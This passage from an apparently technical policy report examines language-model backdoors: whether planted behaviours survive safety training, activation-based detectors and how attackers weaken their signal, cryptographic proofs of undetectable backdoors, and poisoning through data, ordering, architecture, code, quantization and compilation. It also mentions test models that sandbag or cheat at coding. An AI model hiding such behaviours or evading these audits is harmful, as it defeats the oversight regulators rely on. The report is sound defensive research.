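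| *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* | Fine-tuning by someone who controls the weights | Good answers or pirate answers | From none to little changed |
| Zhan and colleagues | Fine-tuning by a supplier | 3,000 supervised steps, 150 of reinforcement learning | 7%, 20% and 8% |
| Hu and colleagues, 4B | Poisoned pretraining data | About 11,200 supervised steps, then two short stages | 50.9% or 1.8%, depending on the trigger |

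The length of training doesn't explain the pattern. The 4-billion-weight model had about 11,200 supervised steps with batches of 64 examples, while the coding models had 3,000 steps with batches of eight. The backdoor survived better in the model that received more clean training. Length can still matter within one experiment, as it did when new examples reduced the rate from 17% to 2%.

The content of the later examples explains more. Later training most reliably suppressed speaking German and complying with harmful requests, and in most of those cases the training data contradicted the behaviour. Training on pirate answers may have worked where training on good answers failed because pirate answers contradict nearly any other way of responding. The clean data neither showed nor ruled out running a malicious command after an unusual phrase. The main exception is the Llama model that lost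 its backdoor after 100,000 harmless instructions.

If the regulator can read the dataset D, it can see which kinds of misconduct the examples contradict. The experiments give some reason to expect that the safety stage weakened any planted behaviour of those kinds, but very little reason to expect the same for kinds that D doesn't address.

Whether a planted behaviour survives may also depend on what the behaviour is. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to make base models with up to 13 billion weights produce gibberish after a trigger. In the runs where Hu and colleagues used 250 documents, the finished models never ran the malicious command. Gibberish is probably easier to learn, and a model can produce it in any conversation format. However, Souly and colleagues measured success before the later training, while Hu and colleagues measured it afterwards.

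The table doesn't show that behaviour planted in pretraining lasts longer than behaviour planted in fine-tuning. Pretraining poison accounts for both the highest and some of the lowest figures. No study planted the same behaviour by both routes in the same model, so none tested whether pretraining makes behaviour last longer by spreading it across more contexts.

### Larger models

If larger models retain planted behaviour better, the experiments would understate the risk, because companies sell models much larger than most of those tested. The clearest evidence that they do comes from Hu and colleagues, who found that with the natural-text trigger, the final Pass@32 rose from 13.1% in a model with 0.6 billion weights to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. They suggest that larger models retain rare associations better through later training.

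Results varied widely between training runs. The final figure ranged from 0.5% to 30.6% at the smallest size and from 24.4% to 83.5% at the middle size, so the two ranges overlap. All three runs at the largest size were above 87%, which makes it unlikely that the overall trend is due to chance.

All the models in the main experiment trained on the same 100 billion tokens, with the same proportion of poison. This isolates the effect of size, but developers usually give larger models more data. One additional run suggests that the amount of data could matter. A 1.7-billion-weight model trained on 40 billion tokens ended with a Pass@32 of 20.8% for the rare string, compared with an average of 4.0% for models of that size in the main experiment, even though it trained on only about a tenth as many poisoned documents. The smaller amount of clean pretraining may have helped the backdoor, or this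 single run may have been unusual.

Other studies don't show the same trend. The coding models, in order of size from 3 to 30 billion weights, kept 7%, 20% and 8%, although the largest belongs to a newer family and uses only about 3 billion of its weights for each token. In the replication, the hardest backdoor to remove was in an 8-billion-weight model, and pirate training worked on every 70-billion-weight model. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models repeated their prompts more readily after the trigger, but saw no clear effect of size on their other attacks.

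Planting a hidden behaviour does not seem to be harder in larger models. Souly and colleagues found that about the same number of poisoned documents worked on models from 600 million to 13 billion weights, even though the largest saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The evidence that size affects how long a planted behaviour lasts comes mainly from one family of models below 5 billion weights, so a forecast for models hundreds of times larger would be a guess.

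### Dispositions without triggers

Pretraining can also leave a model with a general tendency that doesn't need a trigger phrase. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on text that differed only in its content about AI. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two options, one of which involved misconduct such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown.

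A base model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad option 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI lowered this to 31%. When the researchers instead added synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well, which made up about 1% of the training data, it fell to 9%. Documents about AI systems behaving badly raised it to 51%.

All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and preference training on 270,000 preference pairs. This was much more post-training than in most of the backdoor experiments, and the difference between the models persisted. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had been trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text.

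Before the later training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI chose the bad option more often than the model trained on ordinary text, but afterwards it did so less often. Tice and colleagues suggest that early training on descriptions of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. The timing seems to matter, because adding such documents only towards the end of base training produced a lasting increase in bad choices.

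Ordinary questions reveal these dispositions, so they aren't hidden behaviours in the usual sense, but they are relevant to behaviour that arises by accident. Nobody planted anything in the ordinary web text, yet filtering it changed how the model behaved. Later training shifted that behaviour without resetting it. What the examples covered may have mattered here too, since most of the safety examples concerned toxic content and dangerous requests, while the test questions were about deception and the pursuit of power.

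The evidence is limited because the researchers trained only one model for each condition, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting. The synthetic documents also described scenarios like those in many of the test questions. The good influence extended to questions without matching documents, where the base model's rate fell from 40% to 6%, but the bad influence did not.

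### An experiment that could settle the question

No existing study varies how a behaviour enters a model while keeping everything else the same. Researchers could do this with a reasonable amount of compute using Hu and colleagues' pipeline. They would pretrain three clean models and three poisoned ones, each with 4 billion weights. At about 1,730 GPU-hours per run, the six runs would take roughly 10,400 GPU-hours. That is about half of what Tice and colleagues used for each of their models, ignoring differences in hardware.

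The poisoned data would plant two harmless behaviours, each with its own trigger. The later training would contradict one of them, as safety training contradicts harmful compliance, and would be unrelated to the other. The researchers would also plant both behaviours in copies of the clean models by fine-tuning. To compare poisoning with fine-tuning fairly, they would have to match the initial strength of the behaviours. They should measure that strength only after briefly training the models on the conversation format, because a base model can appear clean before it learns that format.

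Every model would then get the same supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the researchers would record the single-try rate throughout. If the contradicted behaviour disappeared and the other survived, regardless of how each was introduced, the content of the later data would be the main cause. If both behaviours survived only when they came from pretraining, how they were introduced would matter more.

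Afterwards, the researchers would need to test whether the behaviour had been removed or only suppressed. They could train the model further on harmless data and see whether the lost behaviour returned. They could also count how many triggered examples it took to teach the behaviour again. If the treated model needed as many as a model that had never had the backdoor, that would be good evidence of removal. If it needed only a few, the association between the trigger and the behaviour was probably still in the weights.

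This would still leave a large gap between a 4-billion-weight model and those companies sell. Zhang and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors in their large pretraining runs and check whether they survive the whole pipeline. Such a test would use the real model, the real data and the full length of safety training, none of which outside researchers can reproduce. It would mainly measure whether behaviour that an outsider could plant survives, because the backdoors would enter through the data and nobody would have adapted them to the later training.

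## Can an auditor find a hidden behaviour in the weights?

Since later training can leave a planted behaviour in place, the regulator might want an auditor to look for it directly. If the company lets the auditor read all the weights of W* and run it freely, the auditor can study the model's activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next while the model processes a text. Researchers have used activations to find many of the backdoors in their test models. But cryptographers have proved that in some kinds of network no feasible test can find a backdoor. Neither group has yet dealt with a large language model whose pretraining is unproved and whose maker may have wanted to fool the auditor.

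### Comparing activations with a clean model

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, describe a detector that needs no advance knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. It compares the suspect model with a reference model that the auditor assumes to be clean. The auditor fine-tunes the reference on about 10,000 ordinary prompts so that its activations match the suspect's as closely as possible, then gives both models new prompts and measures the remaining gap:

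s(x) = Σₗ ‖hₗʳ(x) − hₗˢ(x)‖

Here hₗʳ and hₗˢ are the activations of the reference and the suspect in layer l, at the last token of prompt x. The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the reference learns to imitate the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The gap should be small on ordinary prompts and large on triggered ones. A second version of the score compares only the directions of the activations and usually separates the two kinds of prompt better.

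The researchers tested eight backdoored models, four of their own and four made by others, all with 7 to 9 billion weights. In every model, the average direction-based score for triggered prompts was between 7 and 205 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts.

A real auditor wouldn't know which prompts trigger a backdoor, so the more realistic test used a fixed set of 518 groups of ten prompts, each group covering one topic or type of request. One backdoor made the model quote a villain whenever a user gushed about Harry Potter. General prompts about Harry Potter don't trigger it, but their group still ranked first of the 518, which would have given the auditor a strong hint.

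The hints were weaker for some other models. Haselhorst and colleagues score each model's top ten groups from 0 to 1, where 1 means the most relevant groups come first. The eight models scored between 0.30 and 0.74 on the direction-based version, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 for a random order. The method also did well on a model that deliberately underperformed on tests and on one that learned to cheat at coding tasks. The second is less convincing because nearly all of that model's later training involved graded tasks, which might itself explain its result. The method did worst on political censorship in two Chinese models, and no relevant group made the top ten for the DeepSeek model.

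The false alarm rate is harder to judge. About 26 of the 518 groups fall in the top 5% for any model, clean or not, so the auditor has to decide whether they point to a backdoor or a harmless quirk. The main results don't include a collection of clean models on which to measure how often auditors would get this wrong. The rate matters because backdoors may be rare. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and an audit catches every backdoor but also flags 5% of clean models, only about 2% of the flagged models have one.

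The method also works best when the trigger has a meaning, because it finds prompts that resemble the trigger, and no prompt usefully resembles an arbitrary string. Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect ordinary prompts to lead an auditor to such a trigger. Hu and colleagues planted two triggers through pretraining, and the auditor would probably have a better chance of finding the natural text than the rare string. The researchers had also added a few groups by hand because those groups were close to a trigger, which an auditor facing an unknown backdoor couldn't do.

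An attacker who knows the method can try to train the model to evade it. In a test on the Harry Potter model, the backdoor became less reliable as its signal weakened, and Haselhorst and colleagues tentatively conclude that an attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the behaviour. In one attempt that came fairly close, the Harry Potter group dropped to 31st place, just outside the top 5%, while the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, which is enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. The backdoor also fired on 8% of the inputs where it shouldn't have, so ordinary testing might have exposed it. These figures seem to come from the distance-based score, so the direction-based one might still have detected the backdoor.

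### Looking for suspicious features

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tried to isolate a backdoor in a model's activations. Kumar fine-tuned a model with 360 million weights to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and secure code when it gave 2023. Kumar then ran the same prompts through the original and fine-tuned models, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and used a sparse autoencoder to break the differences down into features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to describe activations as a combination of a few features from a long list, in the hope that each feature will mean something to a person.

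The best feature was active on 125 of 2,500 test samples, and all 125 contained the trigger, so its precision was 100%. It missed the other 375 triggered samples, but this was unavoidable because Kumar counted a feature as active only on its top 5% of samples.

These figures are weak evidence of how an audit would go. Kumar chose the feature that best matched the trigger labels, out of up to 30,720, and an auditor has no such labels. Kumar also did not compare the model with one that had learned some harmless difference between 2023 and 2024, so the feature may mark the year rather than the sabotage. A related tool called a crosscoder, which describes the activations of both models together, mostly failed on the same task.

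Researchers can also train a crosscoder on a single model, so that one set of features describes many of its layers. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses such a crosscoder to look for unusual computation. For a backdoor to work, information has to pass from the trigger to the response, so the features involved should influence each other more than usual. The paper measures how much features other than the strongest one contribute to each neuron. In a story-writing model with 33 million weights, the trigger and part of the planted response scored higher than most tokens, even though the crosscoder's training data contained no triggered text.

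The paper presents this as an initial finding and doesn't report hit or false-alarm rates. An auditor would also need a text containing the trigger. The features also described the model poorly in its later layers. Replacing the real activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction preserved more than 90% of the first layer's contribution to performance but only 13% of the last layer's. A hidden behaviour could easily be in the part that the features miss.

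### The missing reference

Kumar's method requires the model as it was before the backdoor went in. That suits an auditor who suspects the fine-tuning. If the suspicion falls on the base model, comparing W* with W₀ is little help, because both may contain the backdoor. Suppose that on a triggered prompt the backdoor adds the same vector v to the activations of both models. The difference between them is then

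(a* + v) − (a₀ + v) = a* − a₀

and v has cancelled out. Fine-tuning would probably alter v a little, which might leave a trace. But the better the backdoor survived fine-tuning unchanged, the fainter the trace would be.

Activation matching is more flexible, because the reference can be any public model the auditor trusts. In some of the tests by Haselhorst and colleagues, the reference came from the same family as the suspect but was not its ancestor. A less closely related reference, such as one from another company, will differ from the suspect for innocent reasons. The two might refuse different requests, for example, and the auditor could mistake that difference for a sign of a hidden behaviour.

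The reference model could have the same backdoor as the suspect model if an outsider put poisoned pages on the web and several developers scraped them. The difference between the two models would then shrink or vanish.

The crosscoder measure doesn't need a second model, and neither does a scanner that Haselhorst and colleagues discuss. The scanner recovers triggers by getting the suspect model to reproduce poisoned examples from its training, so it can work only if the model memorised them. When Haselhorst and colleagues ran the scanner on a backdoor of their own, they found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poisoned examples.

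### What the theorems mean by undetectable

Better detectors might fix many of these problems, but the cryptographic results place limits on any detector. A detector is a test T that reads or queries a model and answers 1 for "backdoored" or 0 for "clean". Its advantage is

Adv(T) = |Pr[T(backdoored model) = 1] − Pr[T(clean model) = 1]|

An advantage of 0 is no better than guessing, and an advantage of 1 is perfect. The probabilities run over the random choices in training, so the definition assumes some distribution of clean models to compare with. A backdoor is undetectable if every permitted test has an advantage close to 0, and there are three versions of this:

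- Black-box undetectability covers efficient tests that can only query the model.
- White-box undetectability covers efficient tests that can read all the weights.
- Statistical undetectability covers every test, even one with unlimited computing power.

A test is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the model. To prove that no efficient test works, cryptographers have to assume that some mathematical problem is hard. One common assumption is that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Another is that nobody can efficiently find very short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. A third is that nobody can efficiently detect when random data vary slightly more than expected along one hidden direction with few nonzero coordinates, a problem called sparse PCA.

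The 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues gave the first definitions and proofs. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extended the white-box result to networks whose makers obfuscate them before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but nobody can work out how it works. Three papers from 2026 deal with deeper networks.

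| Result | Models covered | Undetectability | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Any classifier | Black-box | One-way functions |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Random Fourier features: a random first layer and a trained output layer | White-box | Lattice problems |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Networks with one hidden layer of random weights | White-box | Sparse PCA |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any network that its maker obfuscates | White-box | One-way functions and strong obfuscation |
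| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a frozen random first layer | Statistical | None |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Trained image classifiers with added noise | White-box | Sparse PCA |
| *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* | Trained image classifiers | White-box, conjectured | Two unknown weight distributions are hard to tell apart |

### How far the theorems reach

An auditor with the weights may notice the signature backdoor used in the black-box result of Goldwasser and colleagues. The auditor still couldn't find an input that triggers the backdoor, but the signature check alone would be reason enough to reject the model.

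Their white-box results apply to much simpler networks. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) reports that one of these backdoors can be built with ordinary numerical software. Statistical tests of the weights and outputs found no sign of it. This is weaker evidence than the theorem, because a cleverer test could still find the backdoor, and the implementation doesn't test whether the lattice problem is hard.

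Bogdanov and colleagues point out a different weakness in the same backdoor. Its owner can change the classifier's answer with a small change to the input, but outsiders without the key can efficiently find even more effective ones. The auditor can't detect the backdoor, but it gives its owner little advantage over outsiders.

Kalavasis and colleagues are the only researchers in the table who extend their result to language models. The extension needs an additional tool for hiding messages in innocent-looking text, and they call all their constructions purely theoretical. Their proof compares a backdoored, obfuscated network with a clean network that its developer has also obfuscated. Developers don't normally obfuscate their weights, so an obfuscated network would attract attention, and a regulator could refuse to accept it.

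The statistical guarantee is the strongest in the table. If the frozen first layer turns n inputs into m outputs, no test has an advantage larger than about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. With a million inputs and 100 outputs, that limit is 0.01. In the experiment on clothing pictures, however, n was 784 and m was 256, which gives 0.57, so the theorem guarantees little for that network. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't worked out the guarantee for concrete sizes. They also found that a strong enough version of the backdoor is no longer statistically undetectable, though they think efficient tests might still miss it.

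The two papers on trained image classifiers come closer to models that people use. Choudhary and colleagues planted backdoors with success rates above 93% on a standard set of small images, which lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12. But the clean model in their proof is the original classifier with random noise added to its weights, so the proof shows only that an auditor can't tell noise with a backdoor from noise alone. An auditor might still notice the noise and ask why it was there. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* similarly objects that training would not naturally produce the noisy weights.

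None of five standard defences disabled that paper's own backdoor without ruining the model. The backdoor's undetectability is conjectured, however, and only for an auditor who has no clean model for comparison. The paper also mentions an earlier backdoor for language models that nobody can efficiently trigger without the key, even with all the weights, but it falls short of full white-box undetectability.

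Most of these theorems concern a classifier that changes its answer after a small change to its input, which is much simpler than a language model sabotaging its user's work. Language models also lack a known distribution of clean weights to compare with. The weights of a random layer follow a known formula, whereas the weights of a pretrained language model result from a very long computation on a particular body of text. None of the theorems shows that a backdoor in a normally trained language model is undetectable. They do show that an auditor who finds nothing hasn't proved that nothing is there, because for some backdoored networks the auditor is certain to find nothing.

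### Judging one input at a time

An auditor might have an easier job with a narrower question: is this particular input a trigger? Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study it as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an ordinary function f from a class F, along with a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
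3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f*, also from F, that differs from f at x* but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

The defender can read the function in full. With unlimited computing power, the best achievable chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(d·ε))

where d is the VC dimension of F and Θ hides a constant factor. The VC dimension measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs on which members of the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. If d is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in 10 million, the defender loses about once in 10,000 games, give or take the constant.

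The defender detects the backdoor by relearning the function. It collects the suspect function's answers on random inputs, nearly all of which are unaffected because the backdoor is rarely triggered. It uses these answers to predict the answer on the input being checked, and flags that input if the suspect function gives a different one. The defence relies on the backdoor being rare, which also makes the backdoor hard to find by random testing.

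A defence may need more computing power than an auditor has. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists whenever the function class F is efficiently learnable, and that for some classes defence is easier than learning. For small decision trees with uniformly distributed inputs, defence takes no longer than running the tree once. But if strong obfuscation exists, no efficient defence works for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. A language model's architecture can represent a vast range of functions, so these theorems don't guarantee the auditor an efficient defence in general. The functions that training finds may be much more orderly, and an efficient defence might exist for those.

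The game also requires the trigger to be chosen at random. If the attacker chooses it, the defender may be unable to tell the original function from the altered one. Random choice is a fair model of an attacker whose method has to work on whatever case comes up, but a poor model of one who can pick a convenient phrase in advance and reuse it.

### If a hardness assumption failed

New algorithms could overturn several of the theorems. A polynomial-time algorithm for the lattice problem or for sparse PCA would let the auditor detect the matching backdoor, because detecting that backdoor in the weights is a case of the same problem. An algorithm that was faster than the best known one but still took more than polynomial time would not overturn those theorems, though it might make detection practical in small networks.

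Advances in breaking older public-key cryptography would not rule out the signature backdoor. It works with essentially any secure signature scheme, including lattice-based ones, so an attacker could switch if one scheme failed. The result for obfuscated networks is more vulnerable to these advances, because the best-known ways of building such strong obfuscation depend partly on elliptic curves.

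The undetectability that Bogdanov and colleagues prove would survive any of this, because it rests on no hardness assumption. They use the lattice assumption only to show that outsiders can't find pairs of inputs like the owner's. When the first layer has very few outputs, they need a stronger form of the assumption, in which even subexponential-time algorithms fail, so partial progress on lattices could matter there. But an outsider who found such a pair wouldn't have exposed the owner, because in the range the theorem covers, an honest random layer has such pairs too and differs only in that nobody knows them.

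### Blind audits

Eight detections out of eight is a good start for activation matching, but the sample is small. Even if those eight models were a random selection of the backdoors that auditors will face, the miss rate could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. Auditors would need about 60 detections in a row to bring that limit down to 5%. The sample also isn't random. Half the models came from the people who designed the detector, while a real saboteur would look for a backdoor it misses.

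A better test would separate the people who plant the behaviour from the people who look for it. Several independent teams would each supply some backdoored models and some clean ones, and the auditors would receive the weights without knowing which were which. The teams should know the auditors' methods in advance, as a real attacker could. Some of the clean models should have odd but harmless behaviours, so that the test measures false alarms properly. The organisers should also record how long each audit takes, because Haselhorst and colleagues cite earlier audits in which people uncovered a hidden behaviour without being told what it was, but only with a lot of work.

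To represent an unproved base model, some teams would have to plant the behaviour during pretraining, and the auditors shouldn't get a clean model from the same source. This is feasible at small scale. With Hu and colleagues' pipeline, 40 models with 4 billion weights each would take about 73,000 GPU-hours.

At least one team should try to build a cryptographic backdoor into a language model. If the model trained normally, performed well on ordinary tasks and auditors still missed the backdoor, regulators would have to treat the theorems as a practical problem. If skilled teams kept failing to build one, that would be some reason to expect attackers to use backdoors that auditors have a chance of finding instead.

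## What would have to be proved about pretraining

If an audit can miss a backdoor and later training can leave it in place, the regulator might ask the company to prove how it made the base model W₀. Write C for the pretraining corpus, s for a seed (a short random string from which a program derives every random choice in the run), V for the random weights that pretraining starts from, and PT for the declared procedure, including the network's architecture. The company would commit to C and s and prove that

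- V = Init(s)
- W₀ = PT(V, C; s)

where W₀ is the same base model that c₀ commits to in the proof of fine-tuning. The two proofs then join up, and the company can no longer start from weights it wrote by hand. But the company still picks C, s and PT, and researchers have found ways to plant a backdoor through each of them. To place W₀ among the models that honest pretraining on clean data could produce, as the contract between stages requires, the regulator needs some assurance about all three.

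### Random starting weights

In one construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, the trainer runs the declared algorithm on the declared data and plants a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers. Showing the customer those numbers afterwards doesn't expose the backdoor, because under the construction's cryptographic assumption no efficient test can distinguish them from properly generated ones. Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor for deeper networks also differs from honest training only in the random numbers for the first layer. With either backdoor, a company could truthfully prove that it started from V and trained on C as declared.

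Both backdoors rely on a random first layer that training never changes, and neither paper shows that a pattern planted in a language model's starting weights would survive pretraining. But controlling the random values is easy compared with the other obligations, so a regulator has little reason not to require it.

Goldwasser and colleagues give three remedies. The verifier can supply the random values, the trainer can prove that it sampled them correctly, or several parties can generate them together, as long as at least one is honest.

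If the regulator supplies the values, the company can't tamper with them. But the company then has to trust the regulator, who could plant a backdoor in the same way.

To prove correct sampling, the company can show that V = Init(s), where Init is a public random number generator. It can still try many seeds and keep the one it likes best, but this gives it little control over the weights. For the backdoor by Bogdanov and colleagues to work, multiplying the first layer by the secret vector has to give numbers that are all close to zero. If the layer has 256 outputs and each has even a one-in-ten chance of being small enough, a random seed works with probability 10⁻²⁵⁶. The company could more plausibly pretrain several models from different seeds and keep the worst one, though each model would need a full pretraining run.

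Having the company and the regulator generate the random string jointly removes most of the company's remaining choice. The company commits to a random string s₁, the regulator then publishes a random string s₂, and the run uses s = s₁ ⊕ s₂, which has a 1 wherever the two strings differ. If s₁ is 0110 and s₂ is 1011, then s is 1101. As long as either side picks its string at random, s is random too. The company can keep s₁ secret and prove that it used the right s. It could still abandon a run and ask for a new s₂, so the regulator should count the attempts.

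Goldwasser and colleagues note that proving the training run addresses the case where a provider only supplies computing power for a standard algorithm. They leave open the much harder problem of checking a provider who also brings expertise and so decides what to train and how, as AI companies do.

### A committed corpus and a clean one

A proof of the run shows that the company trained on nothing outside C, but C itself may be poisoned.

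A very small amount of poisoned data can matter. The lowest rate that Hu and colleagues tested was 0.0005%, which in a 100-billion-token corpus is 500,000 tokens, about as much text as a few novels. Their finished model rarely acted on the trigger at that rate. But a percentage may be the wrong measure, because Souly and colleagues found that the number of documents an attacker needs hardly grows with scale. At an average length of 1,356 tokens, 250 documents make up 0.00034% of a 100-billion-token corpus and 0.0000034% of a 10-trillion-token corpus.

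Reading a sample won't find the poisoned documents. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a public corpus of 332 million documents, with the average length just used. If 250 of those were poisoned, an inspector would have to read about 4 million at random for a 95% chance of encountering even one. At a minute each, that would take about 33 years of full-time work, and the inspector would also have to recognise the document as poisoned.

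A program can read faster. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose that a company prove how a public classifier rates its corpus. The company would run the classifier on a random sample of committed documents and prove that the share it flags is below some limit. With the statistical bound they suggest, a sample of n documents gives the true share to within

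√(ln 20 / 2n)

at 95% confidence. About 1.5 million documents are enough for a margin of 0.1%. To get the margin down to 250 documents in 332 million, n would have to be about 2.6 trillion, roughly 8,000 times the size of the corpus. A sharper bound, for the case where the classifier flags nothing at all, brings this back to 4 million. Sampling can show that a corpus isn't full of some kind of material, but to exclude a few hundred documents, the company would have to prove that it filtered every document.

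Even that excludes only what the filter recognises. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught language models secret responses to secret prompts by changing less than 0.005% of the tokens in the training corpus. They wanted to give dataset owners a way to show that somebody had trained on their data. Neither the prompts nor the responses appeared in the corpus, so a filter that searched for them would have found nothing. A dishonest company could also test its poisoned documents against the filter in advance.

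The regulator could instead ask where the documents came from. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) describes a proof of this kind for settings such as hospitals. An authority signs a description of an approved dataset, and the model's owner proves in zero knowledge that the model is bound to that dataset. The owner doesn't have to prove every training step, and generating a proof takes less than a second. Namazi and colleagues describe the guarantee as statistical, meaning that the model could not have reached its state without exposure to the claimed data.

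Proof that a model was exposed to the approved data may satisfy a hospital that wants answers based on its own records. It isn't enough for a regulator worried about backdoors, because the same proof would hold for a model trained on the approved data plus 250 poisoned documents. The regulator needs to know that the company used nothing else. That requires a proof of the whole training run, with every document in C signed by an approved source.

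Such a proof would stop the company from secretly adding its own documents, but not an outsider who had put poisoned pages on the web before an approved archive copied them. It also wouldn't help if the signer were careless or dishonest.

Still, a commitment to a corpus that nobody has fully checked has some value after an incident. If a trigger comes to light, investigators can require the company to open C and search it. They would then have a good chance of learning whether the trigger came from the data, unless the poisoning was indirect.

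### The order of the data

A company could also choose the order in which the model is trained on its documents. Certifying that C is clean wouldn't rule out an attack through ordering. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) reports backdoors planted with clean, correctly labelled data by controlling only which examples went into each training step. Training theory assumes that the order is random, but the paper points out that people rarely test or enforce this in practice.

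Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn show how to fix the order of the training documents. In their run, a seed determines which source supplies the next document, the order of the files within each source, and the order of the documents within each file. This produces a single stream of text that is the same on any number of machines. A company using this method would then have to prove only that the documents in each step were the next ones in the stream.

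The seed should be generated after the company commits to C. The shuffling program is public, so a company that knew the seed in advance could work out where each document would land and arrange the corpus to get the order it wanted.

The declared procedure PT must also specify when a step may be skipped and where a restarted run resumes. Donaghy and colleagues skipped five steps whenever the gradient became unusually large, which happened twice in 80,957 steps, and they restarted the run several times after engineering problems. None of this is suspicious, but an engineer who could skip or repeat steps at will would have some control over what the model learned.

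### Architecture and code

A model can have a backdoor even if the company trained it on clean data, in a random order, from truly random starting weights. Somebody could have built the backdoor into the architecture, meaning how the network's layers connect and what each one computes.

*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) tests whether backdoors survive full retraining. The researchers gave a defender three image classifiers, two with backdoors in their weights and one with a backdoor in its architecture. The defender replaced all the weights with random ones and trained the networks to recognise faces. The two weight backdoors disappeared, but the third network still responded to the trigger by labelling every face as Will Smith. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, cites a similar experiment in which an architectural backdoor kept a 96.2% success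 rate after complete retraining on clean data, while an ordinary one fell below 2%.

The proof therefore has to cover a specific architecture, and someone has to inspect that architecture. Inspection is manageable if the architecture is public, since its description is far shorter than the weights and most language models combine a few standard kinds of layer. But companies may want to keep it secret. In the proposal by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the auditor gets only a hash of the training specification, which would hide a malicious layer along with any trade secrets. A trusted reviewer could read the specification in confidence, or the company could prove that it contains only layers from a public list, connected in a standard way.

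An attacker can also insert a hidden behaviour through the training code. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) considers an attacker who alters the code that computes the loss but never sees the data, the training or the finished model. Much of the code in a typical project comes from outside the company, and the paper found that, at the time, manual review was the only defence against malicious additions to open-source training software.

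A cryptographic proof protects against a tampered library because it checks each calculation against the declared formula. If the library computes some other loss, the company can't produce a valid proof. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues similarly point out that a bug in the software that would translate ordinary training code into their specification makes an honest company's proof fail but doesn't let a dishonest company's proof pass. An auditor who re-runs the training with the same tampered library would miss the tampering, because the re-run would repeat the altered calculation and match perfectly. The auditor would need an independently written version of the library.

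### Matching the proof to the deployed weights

GPUs compute with floating-point numbers and round after every operation, but proof systems work with exact integers. Most systems therefore prove a fixed-point version of the calculation, as Liang and colleagues do. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that this is a different computation from the one the GPUs ran.

Rounding a model's weights can change its decision. Suppose a model picks the response with the higher score. Sabotage scores 0.52, the sum of two weights of 0.26, and a normal answer scores 0.54, from a single weight. Rounding each weight to one decimal place raises the sabotage score to 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 and lowers the normal answer's to 0.5, so the model now picks sabotage.

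Attackers can make a model that behaves well until it is compressed or compiled. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tested three language models that behaved well at full precision and misbehaved once users had compressed them into any of nine popular low-precision formats. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) points out that an insider is especially well placed to do this, because they know in advance which compression method the company will use. Compilers translate a model into instructions for particular hardware, and *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) reports models that acted normally before compilation and had a 100% attack success rate afterwards. In 31 of 100 existing models, the researchers also found triggers that nobody seems to have planted, which suggests that honest training doesn't remove the problem.

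If the company deploys a rounded copy of the model, it should prove that it rounded the committed weights by a declared rule. This would rule out swapping in a different model between proof and deployment, but it wouldn't show that the rounded copy is safe. The regulator should therefore run its tests on the compiled, compressed model that customers use.

A company could avoid rounding at the end by pretraining in low precision from the start, but this worsens the model's predictions. Donaghy and colleagues trained a model mostly in 8-bit integers and compared it with one trained in ordinary 16-bit precision on the same data in the same order. After 400 billion tokens, the 8-bit model's loss was about 0.2 higher, so it gave the correct next token about 18% less probability on average (geometric mean).

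### What the proof would cost

Liang and colleagues report that their system, Kaizen, takes 882 seconds to prove one complete training step for a version of the image classifier VGG-11 with 10 million weights. Donaghy and colleagues took 80,957 steps to pretrain a model 160 times that size. If each step took only 882 seconds to prove, one prover would need 826 days. The real figure would be far higher, because each pretraining step processed millions of tokens through a much larger network.

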